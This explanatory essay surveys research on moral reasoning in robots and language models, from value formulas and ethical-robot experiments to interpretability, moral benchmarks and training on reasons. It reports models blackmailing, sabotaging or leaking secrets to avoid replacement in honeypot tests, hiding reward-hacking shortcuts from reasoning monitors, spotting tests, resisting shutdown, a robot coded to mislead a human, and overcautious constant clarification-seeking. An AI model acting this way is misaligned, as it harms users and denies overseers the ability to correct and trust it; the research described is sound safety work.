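In one example, balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and an even workload has an importance of 0.5. A community satisfies the first to a degree of 0.5 and the second to a degree of 0.9, so its alignment with fairness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, so a score of 0.475 means little except in comparison with others that use the same importance values.

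Osman and d'Inverno have the people concerned agree on the abstract values, and engineers define the properties that a computer checks. A lot can go wrong in turning the values into properties. As printed, their formula for give and take divides a member's requests for help by their offers, and the satisfaction score rises with the result. The single parents wanted to discourage people who constantly ask for help and never offer it, but an app that calculated this formula correctly would give those people the best scores. However, anyone who reads the formula can find the mistake and fix it.

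*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* likewise turns values into measurable goals, which its agents pursue permanently. The agents may negotiate norms, but a human team decides which values they have and what those values mean. The paper concludes that the agents are not moral agents. The human origin of their values can't be the whole reason, since parents instil values in their children too. But a child can grow up to question those values, and nothing in this design lets an agent question its goals.

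### Imagining the walk first

In the care-robot example, the programmers wrote down how safe each option was. A robot could instead work this out on the spot by simulating what would happen. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built one that does this, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. They put two small humanoid robots in an arena with two possible destinations, one of them dangerous. One robot played the human, and the other had an additional "ethical layer" that checked its plans about once a second.

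The ethical robot guesses where the human is going from the direction of her gaze. It lists up to five places it could go itself, predicts where both of them would end up in each case, and scores the human's safety:

safety = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted distance in metres between the human and the danger. The score is 0.5 at 25 centimetres and rises above 0.75 at about 36 centimetres. Above 0.75, the robot considers its orders and its own safety. At 0.75 or below, it considers only the human's safety. This threshold makes the robot more like the care robot with a safety minimum than the one with a weighted sum.

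Vanderelst and Winfield took their robot's priorities from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's survival. They chose these laws as a convenient test and did not recommend them. In four experiments, the robot avoided danger when it had no orders, went into danger when ordered to, and blocked the human's path to danger even though this took it closer to the danger. When an order conflicted with protecting the human, the robot protected the human before carrying out the order.

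The robot does not need anyone to score each situation in advance, but it depends on its model of people. The model assumes that the human walks in a straight line and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. In the test, another robot played the human and was programmed to stop. A client who has walked to the river every day for forty years might walk around the robot instead.

This design borrows a little from the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that people think ahead by reusing the processes they use to perceive and act. Cognitive scientists had not worked out the computations involved, so Vanderelst and Winfield designed the robot's simulation around what the task required. The robot's steps broadly resemble a person's, in that it simulates an action before evaluating the result, but the mechanism is different.

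*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) suggests that machines can go through the same steps without all behaving well. In its experiment, one robot helped another, which played the part of a human, choose between two buttons, only one of which brought a reward. The helper knew which one and pointed to it whenever the "human" headed for the wrong button, because it ranked outcomes by how good they were for the human. The researchers then changed one line of code so that it ranked outcomes by how good they were for itself, and it went for the rewarded button regardless of what the human wanted. When they instead put a minus sign in front of the human's result, it steered the human away from the right button. All three versions predicted the human's behaviour in the same way and went through the same steps, differing only in what counted in favour of an action.

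### What a proof can cover

Because people write down these machines' values and steps, others can inspect them and sometimes prove things about them. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the ethical layer with this in mind, replacing the single score with an ordered list of comparisons. The robot first compares how far each plan keeps the human from danger, and considers its orders only if the plans are equally safe for the human or both safe enough. It also logs its beliefs, the plans it compared and why it chose one.

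They then used a model checker, a program that tries every combination of information the decision module could receive, to verify that the module obeys Asimov's laws. This would have been much harder if the module had used a single numerical score, because the possible scores are endless. But *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers verified an earlier simulating robot by converting its scores into logical comparisons of how bad an outcome was and who suffered it.

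Bremner and colleagues claim to show that the robot's choices are justified given what it believes ("its actions are taken for the right reasons"), not that it always does the right thing. If a faulty sensor reports that the pavement is dry, the care robot may send its client out onto the ice without violating anything in the proof. The "right reasons" are also the ones somebody put into the program. In their experiments, the robot treats the human as safe beyond 1.5 metres from the danger, and the proof does not show that 1.5 metres is the right distance. A model checker would catch the backwards fairness formula only if somebody had separately specified what the formula was supposed to achieve.

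Someone still has to choose the values, the scores and which features of a situation the machine considers. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) presents the HRI Value Compass, a web tool that helps researchers identify which values matter in a given robot's work. But *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) notes that researchers are still working out shared guidelines for robots that take account of values.

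### A robot with a workspace

VALAWAI, an EU-funded research project, borrows more openly from a theory of the human mind. It aims to build "value-aware" AI, which *Awareness in robotics* (2024) distinguishes from AI that merely behaves in line with human values. A value-aware system represents the values and norms relevant to a situation and uses them to make and justify its decisions. The project is developing tools for medical protocols, social media and social robots.

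The plan for the robots in Abbo and Belpaeme's *Values in Social Robots* is inspired by global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised regions at once. The robot's software will consist of separate components that exchange messages at three levels. The bottom level runs the sensors and motors, the middle level combines information and controls what the robot does, and the top level supervises the other components and adjusts the robot's behaviour. In the care robot, the bottom level might detect a man in a coat by the door, the middle level might start to open the door, and the top level might step in because of the ice.

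If the plan works, the robot will be organised somewhat like human cognition and may share some of its steps, but the mechanism will differ because the robot's components are programs, not brain regions. The theory is about how information becomes conscious and doesn't cover how people weigh safety against autonomy, so a robot could follow it faithfully and still weigh the two quite differently from a conscientious carer.

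Abbo and Belpaeme intend to use language models at the top level, with values written as ordinary text, because these models encode so much about everyday life. They acknowledge that the models reflect the values of only part of humanity and that their reasoning is hard to verify, and they are considering a formal model of values as an alternative. The project has continued to explore language models, and funded *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text. A language model's output might well reflect that the old friend at the door makes the walk safer, even if no programmer had thought of companions. But the client's daughter could not look up in the code how much difference the friend had made.

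## What produces the moral answers of language models

If the client's daughter asks a language model whether her father should go for his walk on the ice with his old friend, the model will probably reply that the friend makes the walk much safer and suggest that they take a phone. It computes this reply using billions of unlabeled numbers.

Researchers have no formula they can read to learn what drives a language model's moral answers. Some measure what happens inside the model while it answers, and others vary the question and see how the answer changes.

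### From predicting words to giving advice

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, it does this for an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly, so that the tokens that really came next would have had higher probabilities. The error for one token is

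loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At 0.5, it is about 0.7.

The formula has no term for morality. But suppose a story runs: "Anna had promised to visit her mother in hospital. She went to the match instead, and all evening she felt". A model that gives "guilty" a higher probability than "proud" will usually have a lower loss on stories like this. People often write about what they owe each other, in novels, court reports, advice columns and quarrels on internet forums. To predict their writing well, a model has to pick up many regularities about promises, harm and blame, and also about cruelty and excuses.

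A base model, which has only been through pretraining, just continues text. It may follow the daughter's question with three more questions, as a forum page might, or with a rude reply. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with the kind of answers they want. They often use human feedback too. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the training program adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters prefer answers that take an old man's wishes seriously, the language model becomes more likely to give such answers to other questions too.

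Developers may write a document describing the values they want a model to have, and some train models on reasons as well as right answers. After training, the model can consult that document only if someone includes it in its input.

Knowing how developers train a model isn't enough to tell us what it has learned. A model could get the raters' approval by responding to the facts, such as the ice and the friend, or by using phrases that usually appear in approved answers. As long as the phrases and the facts occur together, training rewards both approaches equally.

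### Directions for care and fairness

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it updates in each of several dozen layers. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that correspond to moral concepts. They took the concepts from moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with the fine-tuned version of each. For every foundation, they gave the models about 200 short scenarios, recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted one average from another:

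care direction = average for care scenarios − average for comparison scenarios

The comparison scenarios involved other moral foundations or breaches of social convention. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for care and (1, 2) for the rest, the difference would be (4, 0), so the care direction would depend only on the first number. A new text's care score is how far its activations lie in that direction.

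To compare the models with people, the researchers used Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by foundation. The models were given only the posts. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, posts with the relevant label tended to score higher than a baseline of social-norm material, but the scores overlapped heavily. In the best case, sanctity in a small Qwen model, the two sets of scores were about 0.7 standard deviations apart. In the weakest cases, someone using the scores to guess which of two texts, one of each kind, was the moral one would be right little more than 55% of the time. The models make some of the same distinctions as people, but these directions capture them only roughly.

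Base models already had these directions, so text prediction alone must have produced them. Later training made the care direction separate posts more sharply in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but weakened all five directions in a Qwen model of similar size. Yu and colleagues also broke the directions down into narrower features and found that care in the Llama model included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

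They then altered the activations while the models filled in a questionnaire about the five foundations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Adding more of the care direction made a model rate care as more important, and subtracting it did the opposite. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the ratings changed roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. These changes also shifted the models' answers to one of Schwartz's values questionnaires and to a question about politics. Pushing a model towards loyalty, authority and sanctity tended to make its politics more conservative, which fits the pattern seen in people.

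This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed something inside the model and its answers changed too. It still doesn't show that a model relies on the care direction without this intervention. The researchers also measured the effect through questionnaire ratings, and a model that rates care highly might neglect it when it conflicts with something else.

The study by Yu and colleagues mainly provides evidence about whether models share people's reasons. A model's answer can hardly depend on whether someone will suffer unless something inside the model represents suffering, and Yu and colleagues found candidates for that representation. The study provides much less evidence about whether models go through the same steps as people, and none about whether they have the same physical mechanism.

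### The colour of his coat

To find moral concepts inside a language model, researchers often use a probe, a simple program that learns to guess from the model's activations whether a concept is present. A probe can succeed whether or not the model uses that information to reach its answer. Similarly, when the carer rang the daughter, the carer's brain had presumably registered that the client was wearing a blue coat. A good enough scanner might have read that from her brain activity, although the colour had nothing to do with the call.

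In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about moral cases in four written steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at the issue from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each.

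The leading theory changed at 55% to 58% of the transitions between steps, and stayed the same throughout in only about one chain of reasoning in six. But a switch could be a small change of emphasis, because the leading theory typically had only about 35 of the 100 points. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, possibly because the instruction to consider several perspectives encourages them to add up costs and benefits.

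In a separate experiment, requiring six OpenAI models to use only one theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%, so mixing theories may be useful. A carer also mixes theories when she thinks first about her promise to the daughter and then about the ice. But in a small test on the Llama and Qwen models, persuasive messages changed the judgement in 88% of attempts when the reasoning had switched theories, compared with 68% when it had not.

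Huang and colleagues also used probes to read the mix of theories from the activations of Llama and Qwen, the two models they could inspect internally. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, but the researchers estimated that altering activations would reduce switching most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. These estimates are rough, because the researchers altered stored activations without letting the change run through the rest of the model. Even so, finding where a theory was easiest to read did not show the researchers where altering the activations would matter.

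*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines whether wording changes what is active inside a model. The researchers gave the model 54 moral prompts and used software that lists the most active artificial neurons, with AI-written descriptions of what each one responds to. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on the list in trolley problems, versus ninth in other dilemmas and in role-play. Some other prominent neurons seemed to respond to the setting, such as the device that diverts the trolley.

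The researchers gave the model 31 trolley prompts that all posed the same choice between one death and five, but varied either the device or who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite advice in 11. The researchers say incidental vocabulary might steer the verdict, but they collected only one answer per prompt, and the answers might have varied as much if they had repeated a single prompt 31 times. They also did not alter any neurons to test whether those related to ethics affect the answer. As they point out, a small number of such neurons could decide it, and highly ranked ones could have no effect.

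To test whether a consideration produces a model's moral verdict, researchers could remove only that consideration from the model's activations in ordinary cases and see whether the verdict changes. They would also have to remove something irrelevant of similar size for comparison, because almost any damage to the activations may change the answer. Dasdan and colleagues want ethically relevant features to cause the model's answers even when the wording varies. This criterion requires the model to share people's reasons but allows it to implement them in its own way.

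### An hour of sensible conversation

The philosopher Ned Block explained in 1981 that good answers can reveal little about what produces them. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour, all written out by programmers. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each reply, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far. The machine could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typing to both. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, since its programmers had done all the thinking.

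If the daughter asked this machine about the walk, it would give her sensible advice. If she added that the ice had melted, it would sensibly change its advice, because the programmers wrote that conversation too. For an hour, it would pass the test of changing one consideration at a time. But the programmers weighed the considerations, and the machine only looks up the result, as a cash register applies a rule whose purpose only its designer understood.

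Nobody could build Block's lookup table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if very few of the sequences made sense, there would be too many to store. Language models are far too small to be such a table, and they answer questions that nobody has asked before. They may still have memorized some answers. Thousands of web pages discuss the trolley problem, and a model could repeat what they say without being able to handle a new case.

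Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Turing's test in 2000. The judge talks to a person and a machine about morality only, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Allen and his colleagues recognised that this rewards skill at arguing, and considered having judges compare descriptions of the actions of a person and a machine and decide which of the two had acted less morally. They also noticed that judges might be able to identify a machine because it behaved too well. In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that imitation invites deception and can hide poor reasoning. They would rather have designers verify how a system makes its decisions.

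Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) gave a modified moral Turing test to 299 American adults. Without knowing who had written them, the participants rated GPT-4's explanations of moral judgements above people's on almost every quality. When asked which explanations came from a computer, they guessed correctly more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the test, perhaps because its answers seemed better than the human ones.

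### When nobody points out the ice

These tests don't distinguish moral performance from moral competence. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) defines performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Block's machine would perform perfectly for an hour without being competent. Competence in this sense comes close to sharing a person's reasons, but a model could have it without following the steps a person would.

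If a model gives good advice because it responds to the danger and to the client's wishes, it has a fair chance of giving good advice in untested situations. If it responds to the style of the question instead, its record on other questions is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. According to UAB, the American university where one of the researchers works, the researchers think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

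Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, including non-moral ones, whose importance varies with the context. And people around the world who use the same model disagree about morality, so testers can't simply take one group's answers as correct. They recommend combining adversarial tests, meant to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, meant to find positive signs of competence. For the walk, an adversarial test might describe a safe outing in alarming language to see whether the tone alone makes the model object. A confirmatory test might add ice, then a companion, then a heatwave, and check whether the advice changes appropriately each time.

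Most existing tests do little of this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the majority view of a group of people. Almost all used cases in which the author had already selected the facts that matter, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. The carer on the January afternoon had to pick out the ice herself from everything else she could see and hear.

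Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this help matters. Their first experiment used 12 published cases, including the old story of Heinz, who cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered five questions about the cases: which features matter morally, how much, why, what follows overall, and what else one would want to know. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and decided which was better on each question.

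For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. They also included answers from professional philosophers. A new group of 586 people judged the results.

The researchers estimated a score, b, for each model relative to the human answers. A model's chance of beating the human answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b)), so a score of 0.33 means winning about 58% of comparisons. The table converts the models' scores for identifying the morally relevant features into percentages.

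| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any task in the first experiment. In the second, three were worse than people at identifying which features mattered, and two of those, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were also worse at judging how much each feature mattered. All six models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying missing information.

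Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made cases make models look more competent than they are. This explanation is plausible, but the new cases differed from the old ones in two ways. They were messier, and the models could not have seen them in training. A new group of people also wrote the human answers, and theirs may have been better. The judges saw no difference between the philosophers' answers and the public's, so either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or the judges could not recognise that it did.

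All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, which is old for this field. Newer models do very well on at least some ready-made cases. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 chose the more moral of two actions in 98.8% of cases from the Moral Stories collection, while Qwen2.5 72B did so in 49.9%, no better than chance. The collection is older than both models, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-5's training data.

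*MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning that models write as well as their verdicts. It consists of 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 grading criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Larger models did not reliably reason better about the dilemmas, and models tended to favour particular ethical theories.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed MoReBench and traced part of its sceptical result to how the criteria were worded and what they left out. For example, a marking scheme that lists eight considerations will penalise an answer that sensibly raises a ninth and skips two of the eight. The paper finds that current models can identify the moral facts in a structured dilemma and weigh them reasonably, but that they may still fail in messier settings where they have to work out for themselves what matters. Kilov and colleagues' main question therefore remains open for the newest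 models.

Even a model that identifies the right considerations may not act on them. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand moral concepts much better than they act on them. Similarly, some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could state moral norms but behaved irresponsibly. Testing only the advice they give would not reveal this problem in either the models or the patients.

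### What a model writes about its reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested for such omissions by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model had evidently used it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

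Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

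Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety card for the model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

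The same thing could happen with moral reasoning. If raters reward a care model for writing warmly about its client's dignity, it may learn to do so regardless of what decides its answer. Written reasoning is still worth reading. The model in Google's run mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts even at the end. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning has to contain at least some of the steps that lead to the answer. But a model rarely needs to write out its reasoning to judge a familiar dilemma, so it may decide first and write the reasons afterwards.

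Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A question about a runaway trolley looks very much like a test. If a model behaves well only when a question looks like a test, then that appearance is part of what produces the good behaviour, and the model may give a worse answer to the daughter's hurried message about her father.

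Models differ from people less than one might expect here, because people, like Haidt's students, often defend a moral verdict with reasons that did not produce it. Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) had people fill in a survey of moral opinions, then used a magic trick to reverse two of the statements they had marked. When the participants went over their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

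It is hard to check a person's explanation of a moral choice. The daughter has no way to rerun that January afternoon without the ice to see whether the carer would still have phoned. But a researcher can describe the same afternoon to a language model a thousand times, leave the ice out of half the descriptions, and count how often the advice changes.

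## Training on right actions and training on the reasons for them

Researchers can vary a model's training as well as the questions they ask it. They can fine-tune one copy on examples of carers doing the right thing, and another on examples that also explain why it was right. If both copies then give the same advice in every new case, it makes no practical difference which training a model had. If their advice differs, people have a reason to care how a machine learned to behave well, even if nothing in it works the way a person does.

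### Sixty-four rules for one walk

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand descriptions of afternoons, each paired with the carer's decision about whether to ring the daughter. Each description records whether the pavement is icy, whether the client is alone and whether it is after four o'clock. These three features can combine in eight ways. A rule must give a decision for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

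In half of the examples, all three features are present and the carer rings. In the other half, none is present and she lets the client go. The examples cover only two of the eight possible combinations of features, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit all thousand examples. One of these rules is to ring whenever it is after four, like the robot with the timer.

Another thousand examples of the same two kinds would not eliminate any of the rules. Examples of the other six combinations would, but real afternoons differ in far more than three ways, and no developer can cover every combination. A one-sentence explanation can eliminate many of the rules at once. "He could slip on the ice with nobody there to help him up" points to one rule out of the 64, which is to ring if it is icy and he is alone.

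An inspector could read the two care robots' formulas to find out where the robots diverge, but nobody can look up which of the 64 rules a language model has learned.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach a model when to act on its own initiative. The researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

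### Refusing, and saying why

Anthropic ran into a more serious version of this problem with its Claude 4 models. Almost all the examples used to train them to behave well were conversations. In 2025, the company put models in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents, sending emails and using other tools themselves. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed people in such tests. A model that behaved well in conversations could have learned to behave well everywhere or only in conversations.

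In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic worked on the problem. They think that when training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction.

The main comparison used three honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model a tempting opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misconduct rate is how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 22%.

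The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI took the right action despite the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on these reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%.

Next, they added instructions to the model's input while it wrote its responses. The best instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned from the scenarios and responses alone. In these responses, the model discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

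The most efficient examples looked much less like the tests. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. One user protects a power grid from hackers and wonders whether to let automatic defences do more without human approval. The AI declines to name a threshold, asks what went wrong when an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals instead.

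| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the AI refuses | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios in which it refuses and discusses the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last step, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers left this step out, the misconduct rate was 19%, so the advice achieved very little without the rewrite.

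These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons. In one published response written without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats works through its goals, then rejects sabotaging a rival system in a sentence or two. In a response written with the instructions, an AI refuses to falsify data and also plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. Training on responses like the second exposed the model to better alternatives to misconduct as well as better arguments against it. The final rewrite could also have improved both the advice and the reasons for it.

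The results show that two models can both learn from right actions and still behave very differently. They also show that training on advice can change a model's own actions. This was not certain in advance, since both models and people can state moral norms without acting on them.

Another drawback of training directly on test-like scenarios is that it can improve the test score without improving much else. In a broader automated assessment by Kutasov and colleagues, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice misbehaved less than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways too, so this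 comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

### Cream cheese, for two reasons

A developer can also teach the reasons before showing the model any examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns to predict documents that discuss its specification, the developer's description of how it should behave. The documents include internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

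Li and colleagues tested whether the explanation matters by training two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese. One copy's documents attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordable, accessible things, while the other's attributed it to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

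The first copy went on to prefer cheaper, more accessible things in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations fitted both values, and the earlier explanation influenced which one the model extended to new cases. According to The Decoder, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and including both was not enough.

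Li and colleagues then tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, on scenarios like Anthropic's. Each model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations involved no email or tools.

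| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then conversations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a demanding baseline because its conversations already contained reasoning that fitted the specification. For Qwen3, however, the advantage of the documents shrank as the researchers added conversations. With up to 80,000 conversations, training on written reasoning alone also brought misconduct close to zero. The documents may be a more efficient way to teach what enough reasoned examples would also teach, but both methods score almost perfectly on this test, so it can't reveal any remaining difference.

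### Bare rules, more rules and explained rules

A developer that has five rules and room for several more pages could add explanations or further rules. In its constitution, Anthropic grants that clear rules are predictable but warns that they "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement "can adapt to novel situations", as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). But explanations may be too vague to constrain a model when it could gain by misreading them.

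*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers compared models trained on detailed principles with models trained on one general principle, roughly to do what is "good for humanity". The general principle worked surprisingly well, but the detailed ones gave the researchers more control over the behaviour each one addressed.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided the rules into many sub-rules and was as long as the second. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misconduct, so a model can handle new situations better without learning the reasons for its rules. More detailed rules also rule out more combinations.

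Explanations did prevent what the researchers call policy misuse better than sub-rules. In policy misuse, a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, it might treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule requires it to prevent. Qwen2.5 showed policy misuse in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model seems less likely to misuse a rule when it has learned what the rule is meant to protect.

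### What other researchers found

The main results so far come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the most prominent figures cover one family of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations and other companies' models may respond differently.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated parts of Li and colleagues' work independently. When they tested the released Qwen models, they got similar misconduct rates, about 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. The cheese result held up less well. They tried both explanations on six models and calculated whether the documents and the cheese conversations did more together than separately:

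joint effect = both − conversations only − documents only + neither

Suppose the documents alone make a model's answers 10 points more pro-American and the conversations alone add 5. The joint effect is positive only if training on both adds more than 15 points. Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six had a clearly positive joint effect, one had a marginal effect and five had no clear effect. Llama showed a joint effect for America but not for affordability. In three models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them, so the models may have picked up the opinions directly from the documents.

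In a simpler experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. When the sentence said only that this was one question from a larger set of problems, the figure was still 62.5%. More than half of the increase therefore occurred with a sentence that gave no reason for boxing, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Even the sentence about boxing stated a policy without justifying it. An experiment that adds explanations to examples should therefore also include a version that adds irrelevant text.

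De la Fuente and Conmy found that explanations strengthen bad behaviour too. They trained a model to resist being shut down, and it resisted most when the training examples contained explicit first-person arguments that its continued operation mattered. It resisted less when the only reasons given were practical losses, such as unfinished work. So a model can apply a reason in new situations whether or not the reason is good.

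Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and on conversations that displayed them. Training on the conversations improved the model's behaviour in all four safety tests, and training on the documents improved it in most of them. Early versions of the model could list the traits before they reliably displayed them.

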